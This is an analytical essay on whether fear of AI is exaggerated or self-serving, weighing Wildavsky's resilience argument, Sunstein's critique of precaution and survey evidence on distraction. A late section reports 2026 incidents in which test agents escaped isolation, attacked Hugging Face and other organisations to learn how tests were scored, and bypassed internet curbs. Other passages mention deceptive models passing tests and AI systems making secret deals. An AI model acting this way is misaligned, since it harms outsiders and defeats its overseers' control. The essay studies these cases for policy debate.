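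This version of the distraction claim is useful because it holds even if the threat is real. Surveillance does harm whether or not anyone builds a cleaning robot that kills. Malik's general reassurance has held up less well. He described AI as clever bits of software that do good or ill depending on the humans who use them, which doesn't fit the OpenAI agents that targeted Hugging Face's datasets in July 2026.

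By 2024, Malik had turned to the question of who benefits from fear of AI. The Observer ran his essay *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, 2024) under a headline that accused tech giants of "inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny". A few days earlier, during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI had published emails that seem to support the accusation. In one from 2016, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because sharing everything could help somebody unscrupulous build an unsafe system. Musk agreed. The emails are better evidence that the founders believed what they were saying than that safety became an excuse for secrecy, because they were private and OpenAI had no product to sell at the time.

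A related argument is that AI hype and predictions of doom are the same sales pitch. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, published by New Lines Magazine in 2023, points out that two of the loudest people warning of an AI apocalypse were Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It argues that both had made their names with enormous promises, and that predicting the end of the world kept them in the news and made them look like prophets. The article accepts that they may have meant it, and traces their ideas to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members had spent years obsessing over AI, which, the article adds, "does not make them wrong".

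That history is awkward for the sales pitch theory, because people on LessWrong were worrying about superintelligence more than a decade before anyone could subscribe to a chatbot. A commercial motive could explain why executives repeat the idea, but not where it came from. The theory is also more plausible for some buyers than others. An investor might hear "this could end civilisation" and conclude that the technology must be very powerful, but a hospital choosing software for its patient records probably wouldn't.

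Some versions of the charge blame nearly everybody. *Vom Klimakatastrophen-Hype bis zur KI-Apokalypse* (2026), published by EIKE, a German group that rejects mainstream climate science, attributes such scares to a "fear industrial complex" of governments, campaigners, journalists and businesses. Glassner had used the same phrase for the industries that profit from fear. EIKE also says that social media financed by China are spreading the AI scare, which is itself a frightening claim. It lists the hole in the ozone layer among old scares that have dropped out of the news, but that story faded because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

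### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Many critics of AI alarm focus more on how it distracts from other harms than on who profits from it. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of the journal *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today". They meant risks such as biased algorithms and misinformation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this with three survey experiments. They recruited 10,800 people in total through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

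Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

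Reading about doom mostly didn't make people less worried about immediate harms, as it should have if doom distracts them. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

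One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce this result, and found a small difference in the other direction that could easily be chance.

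Participants also rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely than existential ones, even straight after reading about extinction. Glassner's television viewers, by contrast, worried about murder when they should have worried about heart disease. The public may still be afraid of the wrong things, but these ratings don't suggest that it puts extinction ahead of nearer harms, as the editors of *Nature* feared.

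But a survey like this can't settle whether fear of AI hides other harms. Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, whereas real coverage goes on for years. They could also rate two dangers highly at once, while newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Some participants had to rank the dangers, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their test of distraction on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says their finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

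Government actions in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, give mixed evidence on whether fear of extreme dangers distracts from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI and had herself warned about distraction, called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risk were mainly on extreme dangers, and one was on democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. Even if they were, the summit is the critics' best example of distraction.

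Charitable funding doesn't seem to have stopped either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave another $1.33 million over three. The second grant counts against the worst predictions, though one funder doesn't represent them all and the grant might have been in preparation for months.

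A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are generally false. The evidence isn't good enough for that. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about AI, did tell Fortune that the backlash against AI is a coalition of different anxieties, as one would expect if worries reinforce each other. Somebody could check this by counting news stories about AI, as the Center for Media and Public Affairs did for murder. Monthly counts of stories about bias, jobs and extinction would show whether one kind goes down when another goes up.

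### What each party gains

In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself. Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, arguing that AI deserved to be feared. He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

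Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He pointed out that the company had supported SB 53, a California transparency law that exempted firms with annual revenue under $500 million. He also wrote that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups, because they were among its most important customers.

The exemption is the stronger part of that answer. Regulation favours big companies when it costs them proportionally less than it costs small ones, but this law exempted the small ones. The point about startups being customers is weaker, because those that train their own models compete with Anthropic. Sacks's charge would fit a licensing system much better than a transparency law, because licensing keeps companies out of the market if they can't get a licence. Sam Altman suggested licences for the most capable models to a Senate committee in 2023.

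Anthropic isn't the only party with something at stake. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the whole debate as a battle among factions, some of whom have business revenue in mind. The main interests look something like this:

| Party | What it can gain from alarm | What it can gain from calm |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | A reputation for powerful products and for responsibility, and rules that hold back rivals | Customers, faster releases and fewer rules |
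| Investors | Higher valuations, if danger sounds like power | Light regulation and quick growth |
| AI safety charities | Donations, recruits and influence | Very little |
| News media | A bigger audience | Access to companies, and easy stories about new products |
| Politicians | Votes, new powers and a break from harder problems | Investment, campaign money and a lead over foreign rivals |

Most of these parties can gain from either fear or calm, so their interests are a poor guide to what they will say. Some of the largest sums have gone toward promoting calm. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. A 2018 Reuters Institute study that New Lines Magazine cites found that more than half of British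 articles about AI concerned new industry products. The balance may have changed since then, but journalists evidently don't need to predict catastrophe to write about AI.

Safety charities are the exception, because a charity that fights extinction would have trouble raising money if everyone stopped believing in the danger. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaign groups, report that talk of existential risk hasn't mobilised the public for long, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. A charity that only wanted public support would have switched to jobs by now. However, much of the money for AI safety has come from a few rich donors who already believe in the danger, and a charity that depends on them has less reason to care what moves the public.

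### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees of AI companies have also warned about AI, as a group of them did in a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their interests differ from their employers'. An employee gets little of the benefit if regulation holds back a rival, and one who owns shares could lose a lot of money if development slows.

Some insiders have given up or risked money more directly. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew much attention, left two months before his equity vested, according to a column in the Orlando Advocate (2026), which cited this as evidence of his credibility. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

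These sacrifices are good evidence that the two men were sincere, but weaker evidence that they were right, because people have given up far more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, is harder to interpret. According to the news agency ANI, it set out three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step has an obvious drawback for the company, since it lets outsiders see what it is doing.

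The second step gives the most reason for suspicion. If every company agrees to slow down, the leaders keep their lead and spend less to maintain it. In most industries, such an agreement would draw the attention of competition authorities. Anthropic was one of the leaders. But the reactions did not neatly match who stood to gain. Altman agreed with Amodei, as capture would predict. Musk also agreed, although his AI company was behind both of theirs and had reason to dislike a deal that kept it there. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was also trying to catch up, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. Whether companies pause their own training is better evidence of what they believe than what their leaders write.

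### Fear as an argument against regulation

People who want fewer rules for AI can also appeal to fear, though they often present themselves as the calm side. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". In the same message, as the Orlando Advocate column recounts, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That slogan could easily lead to fear of what happens to whoever loses. The columnist, Emil Guillermo, calls this a trap, in which fear of China becomes the argument for going at full speed.

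Others fear stagnation, and the investor Marc Andreessen has warned of it in language at least as lurid as that of most AI safety campaigners. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. He also warned that societies that stop growing go on to collapse.

The vocabulary used to describe fear of AI can also favour one side. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) define a technopanic as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. This definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so it would cover an intense response to nuclear weapons. Two of the three work for the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, which favour light regulation. Those affiliations are a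 reason to read the definition carefully, but the omission would be a problem whoever wrote it.

*The Culture of Fear and the Mass Murders of 2012* (2013), a post on the sociology blog Gun Culture 2.0, uses Glassner's argument against gun control campaigners who seize on rare massacres, but admits that gun rights groups do the same with crime and government tyranny. Both sides of the AI debate can also appeal to fear of China. Amodei has used it to argue for one form of regulation, tighter controls on chip exports. The fear may be reasonable, since China might get ahead and that might be bad. But because both sides can use it, nobody can pick a side by asking which one is trying to frighten people.

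### How much an interest should count

Lawyers have made fortunes from claims over asbestos, which does cause cancer, and tobacco companies made fortunes by wrongly telling smokers not to worry. A financial interest is a reason to trust someone less, and it is possible to estimate fairly exactly how much less.

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that some AI danger is real. A company with nothing to gain would warn you 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 15 per cent of the time, by mistake, if it weren't. Its warning should raise your estimate to 40 per cent. Now suppose the warning comes from a company that can use it to sell its products or hinder its rivals. This company would also warn you 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, but 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise your estimate only to about 14 per cent.

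In this invented example, the company's motive made its warning much weaker evidence of danger, but the warning still raised your estimate. It would have lowered your estimate below 10 per cent only if the company were more likely to warn you when there was no danger than when there was. Critics who treat a profitable warning as evidence of safety are assuming something like that, and they rarely argue for it. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance from an investor who wants fewer rules.

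The kind of claim a witness makes also matters. When Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent, his listeners can't check the figure, so they can judge it by little except his judgement and motives. When a company reports that its agents broke into another firm's computers, the other firm can check the report against its own records. The outside evaluators in Amodei's first step would make more claims checkable, as long as the companies don't choose the evaluators or decide what they publish.

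## Can precaution make people less safe, and does that hold for AI?

Wildavsky argued against precaution because he thought it could itself make people less safe. His argument would apply even if the danger was real and everyone who warned of it was honest, whereas Glassner's is about who benefits from a fear.

He set this out early in 1979 in "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", an article in American Scientist. Like Furedi thirty years later, he found it strange that the richest and longest-lived people in history were becoming so frightened. He doubted that danger could have grown so quickly in so many areas of life at once, and suspected that people had changed more than the dangers had, an idea he later developed with the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Then, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas, which looked like the result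 of taking too much risk rather than too little.

### Trial without error

Wildavsky replied within days in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine. He argued that people make things safe by using them, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, but their users discover faults that the makers then fix in later models. He compared this to science, which advances by rejecting theories, and to democracy, which he valued less for choosing good leaders than for getting rid of bad ones.

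Requiring a guarantee against mistakes would stop this process before it began. Nobody can give such a guarantee anyway, because a critic can always think of another possible harm after an engineer rules one out. Wildavsky believed the steam engine would never have met this requirement. He also suspected that people demanded a guarantee for nuclear power because they had already decided against it.

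He also claimed, less obviously, that fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose a reactor design has a hidden fault that causes an accident once in every 1,000 years of reactor operation. With 200 reactors running, engineers can expect to learn about the fault within about five years and can then repair them all. With ten reactors, they can expect to wait a century, and all ten will contain the fault until then.

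In this example, though, a country that built no reactors would have no reactor accidents. Wildavsky replied with an old Yiddish joke in which a man, asked how his wife is, answers, "Compared to who?" A country without reactors has to get its electricity somewhere else, so he asked whether nuclear power was less safe than the alternatives people could afford. He gave no figures in the letter, but later evidence on deaths supports him, since coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has.

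The steam engine is a less helpful example for him. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in nineteenth-century America, and an 1852 federal inspection law helped reduce the deaths. People did learn from the explosions, but one lesson was that they needed inspectors.

### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky described two ways of coping with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to respond to dangers after they appear and to learn from them. He accepted that every society needs both, since no society could cope if it let every disaster happen first. But he thought governments had come to rely far too heavily on anticipation.

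One reason is that anticipation takes a lot of knowledge. Wildavsky and his son Adam write in their encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety* that people who want to prevent a harm have to know what it will be, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse. Resilience requires resources that are useful in almost any emergency, such as money, knowledge, energy and communications. A country that uses those resources to prevent harms that never happen will have less left for the one it failed to predict.

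Wildavsky also thought that precaution could make disasters rarer but worse. Elaborate safety rules cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so small companies drop out. The remaining large organisations tend to do things the same way, and when something unexpected happens, they all fail together. He recommended using a variety of energy sources, and wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

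Wildavsky developed these ideas in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but argued that resilience is usually better. In a long review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) wrote that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can both predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either is missing, according to Short, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation.

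The book also describes a harsher idea, the "rule of sacrifice", that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If a government rescues every large failing company, for example, the companies survive but the economy stops adapting. Short points out that the rule works only when the parts fail independently. A second generator makes a hospital safer, but if both are in the same basement, one flood can disable them together.

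Short also disputes Wildavsky's evidence. Wildavsky reasoned that society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. But many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and Short credits part of the improvement to governments that monitored public health, which was a form of anticipation. The historical record therefore supports a mixture of the two strategies, but doesn't make clear how much each contributed.

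Short's most important objection is about fairness. Wildavsky counted benefits and harms for society as a whole and paid little attention to who got which. Short doubted that vague future benefits would reassure people "whose lives may be affected adversely by the errors of others".

### Is richer safer?

Wildavsky had another argument that precaution can kill, which doesn't depend on learning from mistakes. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that between 1870 and 1970, almost every increase in American wealth came with greater safety from accidents and disease. If wealth protects people, a safety rule that makes them poorer also puts them in danger.

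If a rule raises the price of everything a family buys, the family may put off seeing a doctor or keep driving a car with bad brakes. Across millions of families, such cutbacks will cause some deaths. Economists have tried to estimate how much money a population has to lose before one more person dies. Dividing a rule's cost by that amount gives an estimate of the deaths it causes, which can be compared with the number it prevents.

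In 1999, Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi put the amount at about $15 million. More recently, Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, estimated it at between $83.1 million and $133.8 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. That was close to the $99.3 million the same pair had calculated in *Death by Regulation* (2017), a working paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. For a rule that costs $1 billion, the estimates give these results:

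| Estimate | Loss that leads to one extra death | Deaths caused by a $1 billion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999) | $15 million | About 67 |
| Broughel and Viscusi, lower bound | $83.1 million | About 12 |
| Broughel and Viscusi, midpoint | $108.5 million | About 9 |
| Broughel and Viscusi, upper bound | $133.8 million | About 7 |

Inflation explains only a small part of the difference, since $15 million in the late 1990s was worth less than $25 million in 2019. To save lives on balance, a $1 billion rule has to prevent at least 67 deaths under the older estimate, but only about nine under the newer one.

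Some popular versions of the argument fail on the newer estimate. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, which discusses Wildavsky, claims that a rule costing consumers $50 million for each life it saves would probably damage their health overall. If every $15 million in costs leads to one death, such a rule would cause more than three deaths for each one it prevented. At the newer estimate of $108.5 million per death, it would cause about one death for every two it prevented, so it would still save lives overall.

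The newer estimate also makes the argument less useful. In 2019, American government agencies valued preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they weighed a rule's costs and benefits. A rule that cost $108.5 million per life saved would already have failed that test by a factor of about ten. The idea that richer is safer still helps answer the claim that no price is too high for safety, but it rarely gives a reason to reject a rule that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would accept.

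All of these figures depend on how much being richer improves health. Rich people live longer partly because they can afford better care, but illness also makes people poor. An estimate that included this second effect would overstate how many deaths rules cause.

Delays caused by AI rules may do more harm than the cost of complying with them. If a rule delayed by one year a medicine that would save 1,000 people a year, 1,000 people would die even if compliance was free. But a rule could also prevent enormous harm. At nine deaths per $1 billion in compliance costs, a $1 billion rule would be expected to prevent more deaths than its cost caused if it lowered the probability of a disaster that killed a million people by one in 100,000. Nobody can currently measure either the delay or the change in probability that accurately, so the "richer is safer" argument can't settle whether a government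 should regulate AI.

### Wildavsky's argument applied to AI

Wildavsky died in 1993, and others applied his work to modern AI. One of the first was Adam Thierer, who later helped write the broad definition of a technopanic. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front, he quotes Wildavsky against trying to settle every worst case in advance. Thierer argues that governments should let people try new AI products without asking permission, and deal with harm afterwards through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. He adds that rules written in advance can restrict harmless products and miss the real problems, which only experience reveals.

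Thierer does accept extreme precaution where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", or directly threatens people's lives. His examples are autonomous weapons and possibly some of the software that police use to profile people. Because he joins the conditions with "or", any one of them seems to be enough. Someone who believes that losing control of AI would be irreversible could therefore accept nearly everything in his essay and still want strict rules for the most powerful systems. Thierer would reply that imagining such a harm isn't enough, since he expects critics to prove the risk and account for the drawbacks of the rules.

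California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies that built the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, drew on Wildavsky to criticize the bill in *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), which takes its title from his book. The paper objects that the bill assumed a government committee could choose the right safety measures. It argues that nobody knows in advance what will make AI safe, so people have to search for safety, and they can do so only by continuing to develop AI.

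This is partly fair to the bill. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, which comes fairly close to requiring safety first. But it let each company write its own safety plan, so different companies could have tried different methods and learned from the results. Wildavsky objected to rules that forbid trials, whereas a rule that makes a company write down what it will test and what it will do if the test goes badly could make its trials more informative.

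AEI also concludes from the rule of sacrifice that open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, should be central to safety. Open models let thousands of people look for faults, but Short's warning about independent failures applies to them. If 10,000 companies run copies of the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

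Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it without drastic measures. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models.

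Narayanan and Kapoor explain the alternative with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into revealing a password. A language model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the customer is a marketer or a thief. If a company trained its model to refuse, it would frustrate the marketers, and the thieves would use another model. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar defenses against more serious dangers, including better security for power grids and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

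Much of this resembles Wildavsky's work, especially the warning that nonproliferation would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everybody exposed to the same failure. But Narayanan and Kapoor take their account of resilience from two legal scholars, Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, and they don't cite Wildavsky in this essay or mention him in its follow-up. They also expect more from governments than he did. Wildavsky trusted markets to produce wealth and knowledge, whereas they call for public research funding, mandatory accident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.

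Their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in May 2026, replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They answer that governments could restrict nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions provide a few months' delay, governments should use that time to prepare.

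They acknowledge that institutions have often failed to build resilience. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies still have weak computer security, and the American government has been slow to help. This is a problem for Wildavsky's argument as well as theirs. He expected a richer society to be more resilient because it could use its wealth on whatever problem came up. But a hospital in a rich country can still have nobody who knows how to stop a cyberattack, and it can't hire and train a security team in time once an attack has begun.

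Societies can also combine resilience with restriction. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compare this to climate change, where a country can both cut emissions and build sea walls. They recommend preparing society for AI, in addition to controlling dangerous systems, because restrictions will become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. The dangers they think society could prepare for include a gradual loss of control to AI systems that make decisions.

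### What if there is only one chance?

Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay drew a long reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who risked his shares. The group agrees with them about a lot, including transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. The main disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with far more capable systems, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research only gradually. They also disagree about how many chances people will get to learn from their mistakes. The group writes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it hopes for a world that offers plenty of chances, but wants to prepare for one in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

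Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in part, that they expect companies to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, they argue, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. The AI Futures Project answers that the least careful companies set the pace. Its example is Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025, after an update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

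AI Futures Project also doubts that defenders can always use AI to protect themselves from AI. This works if the defender's system is loyal, but the group sees no defence left if both sides' systems are pursuing their own goals. In its published scenario, American and Chinese systems make a secret deal without their owners' knowledge. Nobody has seen anything like this happen between countries, and the scenario assumes systems far more capable than today's, but it identifies a kind of failure that better email filters wouldn't fix.

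Unrecoverable errors are the most serious problem for Wildavsky's theory, because trial and error works only if someone survives to learn from the error. Even a small risk of such an error adds up over many trials. Suppose each new generation of AI is one trial, with a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable error. The chance of getting through 50 trials without one is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. If the risk per trial is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 95 per cent over 50 trials, but falls to about 61 per cent over 500.

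Wildavsky could object that this leaves out learning, since the risk should fall as people correct their mistakes. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and drops by a tenth with each trial, the chance of getting through 50 trials is about 90 per cent, and further trials barely lower it. But AI systems also become more powerful from one trial to the next, which could raise the risk. If it starts at just 0.1 per cent and grows by a tenth each time, the chance of getting through 50 trials is only about 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whether the risk is rising or falling can matter more than how large it is at the start.

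We can't tell from a good record whether the risk is rising or falling. A society that had made an unrecoverable mistake wouldn't be around to study it, so anyone who looks back on the history of technology belongs to a society that survived. Even 50 safe trials would be weak evidence that the next one is safe. If the risk were 6 per cent each time, about one society in 20 would still get through all 50.

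Smaller mistakes would provide better evidence. If AI systems cause minor trouble before they cause a catastrophe, engineers can learn from it and reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but call it an engineering problem that developers can test for, partly with the help of other AI systems. The AI Futures Project worries about a system clever enough to behave well until it no longer has to. Such a system would pass its tests, so its developers would see no problem to learn from and would think they could go ahead.

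In his letter, Wildavsky seems to recommend precaution against the worst AI risks. He wrote that a resilient society would guard only against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest after they occurred. An unrecoverable loss of control over AI would be among the most dangerous, however unlikely it was. But in his book he recommends anticipation only when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. Neither is true of loss of control, so the book seems to advise against such precaution.

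The letter gives the better advice on this point. Wildavsky preferred resilience because people learn from errors and recover from them, and that reason doesn't apply when they can do neither. He also advised people to "sample the unknown in small doses", which makes sense only if some doses are too large. But an exception for unrecoverable errors would cover very little of what governments do about AI. A biased hiring program or a chatbot that gives bad legal advice does harm that people can find, correct and pay compensation for, so Wildavsky's case against demanding proof of safety still applies to both.

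Even a justified precaution could backfire in the way he described. If a government allowed only two companies to build the most powerful systems, fewer people would run dangerous trials, but a mistake at either company would matter more and fewer outsiders could spot it. The AI Futures Project disputes this, arguing that a government can respond to a crisis more quickly when it deals with a few large companies than with thousands of small ones. Which arrangement is safer probably depends on the danger. Having many developers helps when failures are local, because the other developers can carry on, but if a single failure anywhere could be final, each additional developer makes one more likely.

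### The agents that got out of their tests

In 2026 AI companies made mistakes of the kind these writers disagree about. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was scored.

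Anthropic then reported mistakes of its own. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, according to "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The incidents went back to April, and malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Wildavsky's supporters can point out that the known damage was limited and that people learned a lot from it. The companies found that their agents would go outside a test to do well in it, and that the barriers around their tests didn't work. Anthropic announced in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training, and METR and other outsiders published reports that rival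 companies could learn from. If a law had banned such tests until somebody proved them safe, the same behaviour might have first appeared in agents customers were already using.

But Hugging Face hadn't agreed to be part of OpenAI's trial, and neither had the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. They bore the risk, while the companies learned from it and will profit from the better product. Short complained in 1990 that Wildavsky's theory treats this kind of unfairness lightly. If the barriers had held, OpenAI could have discovered what its agents were trying to do without anyone outside the company being attacked. The tests needed those barriers, which were a form of anticipation, to keep the doses of risk small.

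The companies were also slow to notice their errors. In the first case the victim, Hugging Face, raised the alarm by disclosing the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably done it, according to its August 2026 technical report on the incident. Anthropic's earliest case was about three months old when the company made it public. Wildavsky's method depends on monitoring, because nobody can learn from a mistake that nobody has noticed.

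The lesson did not prevent another failure. Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This incident was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. It could mean the new controls were working better, or the problem was harder to fix than OpenAI had thought. Counting such failures over time, relative to the number and capability of the agents a company runs, would show whether the risk is falling as Wildavsky would expect.

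Wildavsky's views on the law suggest a remedy for the unfairness. He liked the traditional law of injuries, which makes people pay for harm they cause through their own fault, because the payment fits the harm that actually occurred. Under that approach, an AI company could keep testing but would have to compensate any outsider its agents attacked. The company would then have a strong reason to build better barriers, and the government wouldn't have to decide what they should look like.

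Short was sceptical of this too, noting that lawsuits had done little to deter companies from causing injuries that stayed hidden for years. Hugging Face noticed the attack and knows whom to blame, but a small clinic might never find out that an AI agent had copied its patients' records. Compensation is also a limited response to the AI Futures Project's worry, since after an unrecoverable error there might be nobody left to sue.

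## Is it a mistake to act on worst cases?

If nobody would be left to sue after the worst AI failures, any protection against them has to come beforehand, while the evidence is still incomplete. Furedi sees readiness to act on such evidence as a symptom of a fearful culture. But acting on it is also a decision, which can be good or bad whatever the mood of the people who make it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions with uncertain results, offers some ways to judge that decision.

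### The principle that forbids everything

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution. He accepted the weak form in the Rio Declaration but criticized the strong form, which he took to require regulating any scientifically plausible danger, however thin the evidence.

Most critics of the strong form complain that it is too strict, but Sunstein objected that it gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own. Like Wildavsky, he asked what would replace nuclear power, and he noted that patients may die while a new medicine goes through long trials.

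Sunstein's most detailed example was a proposal to cut the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit could kill more than 100 people a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Sunstein cited an estimate that regulation causes one death for every $7 million it costs, which would mean the new limit could kill nearly 30 people a year. Broughel and Viscusi's newer estimate would make it about two. Officials also feared that the cost would drive people to private wells, which contain more arsenic. Someone determined to avoid every possible harm could not choose either limit.

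Sunstein thought people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and they assume that nature is safer than technology. They also neglect how likely a harm is. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, residents took precautions such as extra driving, which probably put some of them in more danger. This explanation is more modest than Furedi's because it relies on habits of mind that people could have in any society and doesn't require a culture of fear.

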